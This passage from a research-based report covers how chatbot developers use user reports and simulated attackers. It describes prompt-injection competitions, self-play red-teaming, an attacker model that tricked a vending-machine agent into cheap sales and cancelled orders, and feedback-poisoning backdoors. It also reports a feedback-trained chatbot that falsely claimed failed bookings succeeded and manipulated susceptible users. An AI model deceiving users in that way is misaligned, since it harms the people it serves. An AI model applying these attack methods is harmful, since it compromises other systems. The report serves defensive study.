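The detector did badly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the collection, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that drew harmful answers. They also tested a method that takes a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer, replaces its request with ten other harmful ones, and checks whether the new prompts draw harmful answers too. This method caught 51% and 79%. Because it relies on a prompt's effect and not its wording, it can find new families of jailbreak for a developer to train on, although it was less accurate than the retrained detector on human-written jailbreaks.

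Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The people who wrote the jailbreaks were adapting, since OpenAI kept fixing the ones that became popular. But they were trying to get past ChatGPT, and had no reason to change wording that only this detector would have recognised.

### When attackers can respond to the fix

Experiments on stored attacks can show that a fix transfers within a family of attacks, from one wording to another or from this month's version to the next, but not how well the fix holds up when people write new prompts in response to it. The theoretical worst case includes such people. *PIArena* (2026), a comparison of defences against prompt injection, found that attacks revised after each failure succeeded much more often than fixed ones, and concluded that testing on fixed attacks alone gives "a false sense of security".

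*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition, run by Microsoft and others, in which 839 participants sent messages to a simulated email assistant to try to make it send an unauthorised email. Participants couldn't read the assistant's replies, but they could adjust their attacks because they knew which defences they faced and learned which stages of an attack had worked. They made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts.

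After the main phase, the organisers blocked the attacks they had seen and close paraphrases of them, installed a newer version of a commercial injection detector, and reopened the competition. Participants again found attacks that worked. It is hard to tell how much the update helped by comparing success rates between the phases, because the second phase had easier email scenarios, several new defences at once, and some new participants.

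The attacks from the competition also worked against models trained beforehand. Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had failed on fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks, which used a few hundred fixed templates. It failed on 32% of the prompts from the competition. The participants had written those prompts against other models and could not adapt them to SecAlign, so the difference comes from the variety of human attacks alone.

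Guo and colleagues ran the cleanest test with attackers who could adapt. They hired 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after its training and let them revise their prompts as often as they liked. The people who broke a given system on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The success rate here is the share of assigned tasks in which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| System | Success rate | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
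|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Attack success fell by about two-thirds, even though people tried harder against the trained model. This is good evidence that adversarial training can hold up against determined humans, at least when they make an average of about 50 attempts each. It doesn't show whether training on users' prompts helps, because the attacks used in training came from a language model. Wallace and colleagues likewise used human attacks to evaluate training against a simulated attacker.

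To measure the value of user reports, a developer would have to combine these designs by training a model on real reports, then letting people attack the old and new models side by side with the same tasks and rewards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another competition, run in waves, in which 464 people with live feedback produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. A developer could train on the attacks from one wave and invite the same people back for the next.

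Some attackers might abandon this family of attacks altogether. *PIArena* points out that an attacker whose aim fits the user's task doesn't need to give the model any instructions. If the bank's developer trained the chatbot to ignore every hidden command in a fund's brochure, whoever made the brochure could print a false figure for the fund's returns instead. The chatbot would then include that figure in the summary the customer asked for.

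## Experiments that train against a simulated bad user

Unlike a stored attack, a bad-user model can try something else after the developer fixes a weakness, so training can include the attacker's response to each fix. The bank's simulated customer might begin by asking for stories. Once the chatbot handles stories well, that request stops earning a reward, and the simulated customer has to find another approach.

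Academic researchers have tested training against a simulated bad user on small models that train in a few hours. OpenAI has done it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main products. In both cases the assistant became much harder for simulated attackers to break, but there is less evidence about human attackers.

### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both the attacker and the assistant. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with one of 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, the dataset built from real users' tactics. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The model disguises the request under one set of instructions, then answers the disguised version under another. It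 can reason before it writes in either role, but it can't see its reasoning from the other role. A separate model then judges whether the disguised request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

The attacker earns a reward if the assistant gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. It could earn the reward by getting the bank's chatbot to write a story that names a real fund, or by making an innocent question about fees look so suspicious that the chatbot declines it. A chatbot that refused everything would therefore lose reward on the harmless half of the requests. The attacker loses reward if its disguise turns a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse.

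Liu and colleagues prove that the assistant is safe in a simplified version of this game if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They assume that a reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1 and gives a plain refusal 0. The assistant could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker can't lower that score by switching to any other prompt, so the assistant's score is at least 0 on every possible prompt, which counts as safe.

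This is a worst-case guarantee, which no finite list of failure prompts can give, but it covers only the harms that the reward model detects. The score is also an average over the assistant's possible answers to a prompt, so an occasional answer can still be bad. Real training stops well short of the equilibrium, as the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates, the share of test prompts that produced a harmful answer.

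| Training | Disguised requests, WildJailbreak | Disguised requests, WildGuardTest | Jailbreak templates shared by users | Disguised harmless requests answered | Win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 16.9% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
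| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play alone produced the most robust model but made it much worse at general conversation. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in 30,000 ordinary prompts with answers written by the original model. This restored the model's conversational ability but made it somewhat less robust. On the templates that users had shared, it was no longer any more robust than a model trained on fixed attacks.

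In its main comparison, between the last two rows, the paper reports that self-play improved safety by an additional 17.33%. To within rounding, this figure is the average of the relative changes on 11 measures, not a fall of 17 percentage points in attack success. Two of the measures count harmless requests answered. More than half of the total comes from one test with undisguised harmful requests, where attack success fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that test, the average would be about 9%. On the two sets of disguised requests in the table, self-play reduced attack success by about a quarter on one and a third on the other, compared with fixed attacks.

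The effect on ordinary users depended on the model. The Qwen model answered slightly fewer disguised harmless requests than before, but slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a separate test of over-refusal (96.3%, up from 95.6%). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model declined more, answering 93.6% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.4%, while its win rate in general conversation fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Without the private reasoning, the same Llama model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests.

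The assistant's progress also kept the attacker from settling on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an assistant that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Tava found that attacks narrowed even while the assistant was learning, so self-play alone may not keep them varied. Liu and colleagues' attacker also had to preserve the intent of thousands of different requests, which probably helped maintain variety.

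The researchers tested the trained Qwen model with three automated attack methods that they had not used in training. The attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that repeatedly refines a single prompt, and from 17.0% to 10.5% for one that searches for effective wordings. For attacks spread over several turns, it fell from 76% to 66%. This drop was proportionally the smallest, possibly because Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges.

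### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them, but did worse than the self-play model on most new attacks. Wallace and colleagues start from the same problem, arguing that the usual collections of attacks, which come from human testers, instructed language models and deployed products, are too small. A model can quickly learn the patterns in such a collection and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. If so, users' reports alone will not make a model robust, however carefully the developer processes them.

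In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacking model that specialises in prompt injection. It was built from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. To create training scenarios for GPT-Red, OpenAI took tasks it already used to train assistants, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code, and gave an attacker control of one small part of each.

In the example of the customer who asks for a summary of a fund's brochure, the attacker gets a goal, such as having the chatbot recommend the fund, and may edit only the brochure. It usually sees the customer's latest message and the original text. It alters the brochure, tries it on the chatbot, reads the result and revises. It eventually submits one final version, and the software discards the trial runs. The attack must then pass checks that it is legitimate. If it does, the chatbot works through the task with the altered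 brochure, both models receive their rewards, and reinforcement learning updates them.

The trial runs make the attacker more efficient. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker either make repeated independent attempts or build on its earlier ones. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more test cases when it built on earlier attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

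The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. The attacker can change a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's own instructions to the assistant. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, for example attacks that don't match the format a tool would produce. When GPT-Red practises jailbreaks, one further check rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the assistant to translate or rework it, and another rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

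The rewards in the injection training are asymmetric, so both sides can fail. If the chatbot refuses to open the brochure, the attacker fails, but the chatbot also gets no reward because the customer still has no summary. The injection training therefore discourages over-refusal. In the jailbreak training, by contrast, a rubric measures how close the assistant's answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the assistant tries to lower that score. Under this rule alone, a blanket refusal would do as well as a careful, helpful answer.

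Beutel and colleagues kept attacks varied by rewarding the attacker for differences, while Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a variety of defending models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust to different things, it did better by probing each one for weaknesses. To check this, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks that had beaten one model on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had not just found a single attack that worked on every model.

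A smaller controlled experiment tested whether training the attacker makes the model more robust. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model in three ways: against an instructed attacker, against one that could also make trial runs, and in self-play, which trains the attacker too. Self-play improved the model fastest and made it the most robust to attacks held out from training. But none of the three versions trained on attacks from people, so the experiment doesn't show how self-play compares with training on a large collection of user reports.

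### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and then tested the new model in several ways.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Injections typed directly into the chat | GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks in scenarios from a public competition | GPT-Red, revising as it went | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attack sets held out from training | Mostly GPT-Red | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
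| Replay of attacks from the same competition | People attacking other models | None succeeded |

The replay first showed one success, which turned out to be a grading error when a person inspected it.

The third row looks much worse than the others because OpenAI deliberately made this test harder. It ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held entire groups of tasks out of training, including all those that involved writing code in a real software project. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. The training therefore carried over only partly to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks.

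Even at low success rates, an attacker who keeps trying can get through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for attacks hidden in outside content of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. If every try had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 54% of the time. In practice, successes probably cluster in certain scenarios, which would make some tasks safer than this estimate and others less safe. The tests also left out the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the rates for those products should be lower.

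The replay is the only test in the table that uses attacks written by people. The competitors wrote them for other models and couldn't revise them in response to GPT-5.6's replies. The result is still good, and much better than Meta's SecAlign achieved against replayed attacks from the email competition. But it shows only that GPT-5.6 resists these particular attacks, not that it would resist the same people if they could try again.

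In most of the other tests, the attacks came from the same model that had supplied the training material. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the competition exercise, but GPT-5.6 had already been trained on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to make, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. OpenAI has since moved in this direction by running new rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra, the successor released in September 2026, with its latest attacking models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

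It is also hard to say how much of the improvement from one release to the next is due to GPT-Red. Each new model differs from the last in many ways, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ on which). The clearest sign of GPT-Red's effect comes from a kind of attack that one of those predecessors discovered. The attacker writes text that resembles the model's private reasoning, and the model mistakes it for its own. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

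Wallace and colleagues reported in their GPT-Red announcement that they had tested for over-refusal and loss of general ability, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. The announcement gives no figures, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

### Why human reports are still useful

Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from the public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.5 without special training did about as well as the human testers when it couldn't try out an attack first, and clearly better when it could. Some of GPT-Red's advantage therefore comes from the chance to experiment, and the rest from its training.

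The paper notes in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not. The comparison could not have shown this human strength, because the organisers had already decided what the assistant was doing, where the attacker could write and what counted as success. Attackers only had to choose the wording.

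A real attacker chooses all of these. If the bank's training scenarios reward the simulated attacker only when the chatbot obeys a hidden command, that attacker will never learn to print a false figure in the brochure instead, however much computing power the developer adds. One report from a customer who noticed the wrong figure would be enough for the developer to add the missing scenario.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The bank customer's request for a story belongs to this last group, so a report of a failure like hers would add the most. The Next Web notes that human testers keep catching things GPT-Red misses, and quotes Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University: "I think human expertise will still be very important."

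Developers can also combine users' reports with simulated bad users. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red was easy to steer with a few examples or general guidance about tactics, which users' reports could supply. OpenAI still uses both. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. It also used expert testers. When people report jailbreaks, OpenAI reproduces them, addresses them and tests again.

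### Fitting the simulator instead of people

Another weakness of training against a simulated user is that the assistant may learn to handle the simulator and not the people it stands for. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured this with ordinary users. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in who played the user during training. For one copy, it was a language model instructed to act like a person, and for another, it was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Two other language models scored the conversations, and these scores served as the reward.

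The table shows each finished assistant's scores out of 100 with different simulated users. Scores are comparable only within a row, because high scores are easier to get with some simulated users than with others.

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the simulator based on real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
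| Simulator based on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second simulator, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The last two rows show that much of the improvement depended on having a cooperative user. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that the role-playing model was a good training partner.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write blog posts, stories and personal statements with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though training had raised its scores from the judges by 20 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

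Giving the role-playing model varied personalities and a real user's opening message produced better assistants, though still worse ones than the simulator based on real users did. Replacing the role-playing model with a larger and more capable one made no clear difference, perhaps because writing better doesn't make a model act more like a typical user. A larger version of the simulator based on real users did produce a better assistant. These results are a reason to collect real conversations even if the developer plans to train entirely on simulated ones.

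Nobody in this study was attacking anything, so it applies to bad-user models only by a limited analogy. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on machine-written attacks, and it still became harder for people to break. An attack doesn't have to sound human to expose a weakness that humans also exploit. The difference between machine-written and human prompts may matter more for the harmless requests in the training data. If a language model writes them all, the bank's chatbot may learn to accept tidy, well-explained requests for stories and still refuse the hurried ones that customers send.

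### Simulated users who resist

Simulated users can also be too easy to win over. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, studied assistants that try to bring a conversation to a goal, such as persuading someone to give to charity or agreeing on a price. An assistant that practises on compliant users may succeed in simulation and then fail with anyone who objects. Their method, MASP, trains the user as well, in alternation with the assistant. After each exchange the simulated user's reward is:

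reward = −a × progress + b × rationality

Progress measures how far the exchange moved the user's estimated beliefs, wishes and intentions towards the assistant's goal. Rationality is 1 if a judge considers the reply reasonable for someone in that state of mind and −1 if not. The constants a and b weight the two terms. With the progress term alone, the simulated user would learn to reject everything, and the assistant would learn nothing from it. The rationality term gives the simulated user a reason to concede when the assistant has made a good case.

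The researchers tested the assistants on 99 charity conversations, with an easy user that imitated the original data and a hard one trained to resist. In the table, a success is reasoned if the user's replies were also consistently rational until the user agreed. The scripts are hand-written routines that guide the assistant's opening and its final request.

| Assistant | Easy user: success | Easy user: reasoned success | Hard user: success | Hard user: reasoned success |
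|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 61.6% | 38.4% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Scripts, no self-play | 67.7% | 43.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-play and scripts (MASP) | 85.9% | 55.6% | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| Same, without the opening script | 82.8% | 28.3% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| Self-play, no scripts | 60.6% | 40.4% | 62.6% | 39.4% |

MASP did best in every column, but in about a third of its successes with the easy user, the user gave in without good reason. Without the opening script, the assistant learned to ask for a donation early. It still succeeded often, but usually before it had given the user a reason to agree, which a developer who counted only successes would hardly have noticed. The last row also weakens the case for self-play, because self-play without the scripts did little better than imitation.

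Like Suh and colleagues' first row, these figures come entirely from simulated users. People checked the judge's labels and agreed with 91.8% of them, but no person talked to the assistants. The experiment shows that resistant simulated users change what an assistant learns and expose successes that come too easily, but it doesn't show that the assistant would persuade more people. The rationality term may be the most useful idea for a bad-user model, because it could keep a simulated customer persistent without letting him behave in ways no real customer would.

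### The attacker as a tool for misuse

An attacking model good enough to improve an assistant can also attack other people's systems. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and was built by another company, Andon Labs. They gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced the work.

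OpenAI keeps GPT-Red as a separate model for internal use. The models OpenAI sells learn from GPT-Red's attacks but don't receive the training that taught it to attack. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) confirms that GPT-Red is not a product. OpenAI published a description of the method, and one of the researchers, Chris Choquette-Choo, played down the risk that others would copy it. "It's not a trivial thing that someone could easily do," he said in remarks that The Next Web reproduced.

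That is plausible for an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, given the computing power and the many training scenarios it needed. Weaker attackers take much less computing power to train. Liu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model in about three and a half hours. They released their code and acknowledge that others could use the model's attacks against less secure models. Older systems are particularly exposed. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training and found that they worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones.

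Self-RedTeam's design also rules out OpenAI's precaution. Because one model learns both roles, a developer who publishes the assistant also publishes the attacker, and anyone who downloads the model could presumably give it the attacker's instructions. Training two separate models avoids this but takes more computing power and memory.

Keeping GPT-Red private also has drawbacks. The bank can't run it against its own chatbot, which has its own instructions and rule about funds, and outside researchers can't use it to check OpenAI's results. Both have to rely on weaker attacking models, hired testers, or customer reports.

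## Experiments in which user ratings are false or exploited

A customer's report helps the bank only if the judgement attached to it is right, and that judgement can be wrong because the customer is dishonest or mistaken. Someone paid to promote a fund might press thumbs-up whenever the chatbot recommends it, hoping that the next version will recommend it to everyone. This is *feedback poisoning*, the submission of false ratings or reports so that later training changes the model as the attacker wishes. An honest customer may press thumbs-up because he believes the chatbot when it wrongly tells him that it has cancelled a standing payment. Training on his rating then rewards a false statement, and banning every dishonest account would not remove that rating from the data.

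### How much false data an attacker needs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator hired to write prompts and compare the answers. They simulated this annotator by altering part of a public Anthropic preference dataset, adding a secret trigger to the prompts and labeling the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker aimed to create a backdoor that would make the chatbot comply with any harmful request.

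A reward model with 7 billion parameters normally scored the harmless answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. Poisoning just 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, lowered this to 42.5% when the prompt contained the trigger, so the model then scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs.

Changing the final chatbot took about 5%, ten times as much. The attacker can mislabel stored answers, but not the new ones that the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. The attacker needed only 3% when targeting one harmful topic, or when the chatbot trained on the data twice. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training.

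DPO has no separate reward model, which may make it easier to poison. According to *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, later researchers planted backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons to a stored dataset may need to add many.

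### An attacker with only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what an ordinary user could achieve. They mostly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from a simulated attacker and the other 1,800 were ordinary preference data. The attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news or write insecure code.

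In an upper-bound test, the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, which users can't do because the chatbot writes its own answers. In the realistic version, the attacker chose only the prompts and the votes, and so had to get the model to make the false claim some of the time and then vote for those answers.

| Attacker's aim | Attacker's access | Bad option chosen in multiple-choice questions | Bad open-ended answers |
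|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and votes | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 80.7% (34% before) | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 53% | 60% |

The first two rows show that, with the same number of poisoned examples, 93% of open-ended answers about the animal were false without the restriction to prompts and votes, while the answers were almost unaffected with it. The multiple-choice figures make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation, because the model had to pick one of two statements and a modest change in its probabilities could reverse the choice. The two kinds of false fact had little effect on open-ended answers, even with 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000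 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers were false.

Insecure code is the more worrying case. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to overturn what it knows. A campaign to make the bank's chatbot recommend a fund would probably resemble the code attack, since the chatbot can already recommend funds.

The attack was much weaker with DPO. The paper reports 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% for open-ended answers. It calls this comparable to KTO, although KTO's multiple-choice figures were 51% and 65%. The researchers tested only small open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

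### Whether honest ratings dilute false ones

Having millions of honest ratings would protect a company from a few hundred false ones if an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the data. If that share were 5%, an attacker would have to submit 50,000 of every million ratings. But if the attack took a fixed number, such as 250, that would be only 0.025% of a million, and a still smaller share as the company collected more ratings.

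Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

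They found the same pattern in later training, when they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the attacker wrote the bad text directly rather than using user ratings, as in the upper-bound test of *LLM Hypnosis*. But Hillel and colleagues saw a similar effect with votes. When ordinary examples outnumbered the false financial news by a hundred to one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time in multiple-choice questions.

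Rando and Tramèr, however, found that a backdoor was weaker after two passes through data that was 3% poisoned than after one pass through data that was 5% poisoned, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, although repeating examples isn't the same as adding new ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, and they didn't test whether any would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot. Developers can't rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data, but there is no evidence that 250 false thumbs-ups would change a commercial chatbot.

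### Honest approval of bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the danger from users who aren't trying to corrupt anything. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. KTO then used the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

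In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot behaved safely at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

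Most people seeking help with an addiction presumably would not reward such encouragement. So the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible and had the other 98% approve of sound advice. The chatbot could read some background on each user, including character traits. It learned to manipulate the susceptible users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Some invented approval rates show why training on approval can produce this:

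| Chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Harmful encouragement only for the susceptible | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting susceptible users gains only 1.4 points over sound advice, but it has the highest average, so training for approval favours it. The chatbot must be able to recognise these users. Paid labellers are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

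The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to give exploitable ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence from human evaluators in milder settings, where training on an imperfect measure of approval taught models to persuade people that wrong answers and faulty programs were right.

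### Why harmlessness data and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing ordinary harmlessness data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The added examples came from other kinds of conversation, so the chatbot could probably learn to behave well in those and still exploit users wherever that earned approval. The extra data did improve its scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

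A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This helped in several settings, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by dwelling on a customer's worry about reading subtitles at a film festival. This also avoids admitting the error, and is harder for a filter to recognise as manipulation.

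In the conversations about harmful urges, the filter detected most of the bad answers, but the chatbot still learned to give them because it was trained on borderline conversations that the filter had passed as harmless. Presumably users still rated the most indulgent of these highest, so each round of training made the chatbot more indulgent. Using the rejected conversations as bad examples, instead of discarding them, didn't reliably solve the problem.

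### Getting the judgement from someone else

A developer can also keep users' prompts and ignore their votes. Rando and Tramèr suggested, but didn't test, having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. OpenAI separated the two jobs in a similar way when it used rubrics for GPT-4. A dishonest user could still influence which prompts the developer trains on, but not how the answers are ranked.

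To catch a user's honest mistake, the judge has to know something the user doesn't. The bank can check its records to see whether the payment stopped. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested an ideal version of this defence, in which a model earned its reward only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Its answers became more accurate, and people's mistaken approval rose much less than when the model trained on the imperfect reward. But many requests, including the one for a story about an adviser, have no such record or test.

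Models also fix faulty answers less often when they rely on their own judgement instead of the user's. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had complained about during conversations, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

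The researchers then picked out the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had worked. A strong judging model, which did not see the complaint, compared the two revisions. It preferred the working revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had worked. The check was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted, and there the judge chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases.

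A developer who lets such a judge overrule users may therefore discard the reports the model would have learned most from. Showing the judge the user's complaint as a claim to check might help, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test that. Another compromise is to give approval a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a system for improving chatbots in production, uses predicted thumbs-ups as one score for ranking candidate answers, but not as a direct training reward.

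### Limiting the influence of one account

Limiting how many ratings count from each account forces an attacker to use more accounts to poison the feedback. If an attack needs 250 false ratings and the developer counts at most five per account, the attacker needs 50 accounts. No experiment described here measured such a cap in chatbot training, but there is evidence from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in simulations that roughly a thousand false votes could change the rankings. The site already limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and a further test to keep out bots. The researchers estimated that these measures would substantially raise the cost of an attack.

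Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anybody. But with k raters, any method under which nobody can gain by lying may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or 1% for 100 raters.

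Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Suppose the ratings of five customers imply scores of −2, −1, −1, 0 and +50 for naming a real fund. The mean is 9.2, which is positive only because of the one extreme customer, but the median is −1. Under certain assumptions, this method leaves raters little to gain from lying. But it needs many ratings from each person, and a customer who presses the report button once provides too few. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results for simple reward functions and didn't train a chatbot.

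Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead limited the influence of individual comparisons. For the simple models they studied, they could calculate before training how much reversing a comparison would affect the result. The effect is larger when the two answers differ more. Their method removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, where K is the developer's upper estimate of how many are false.

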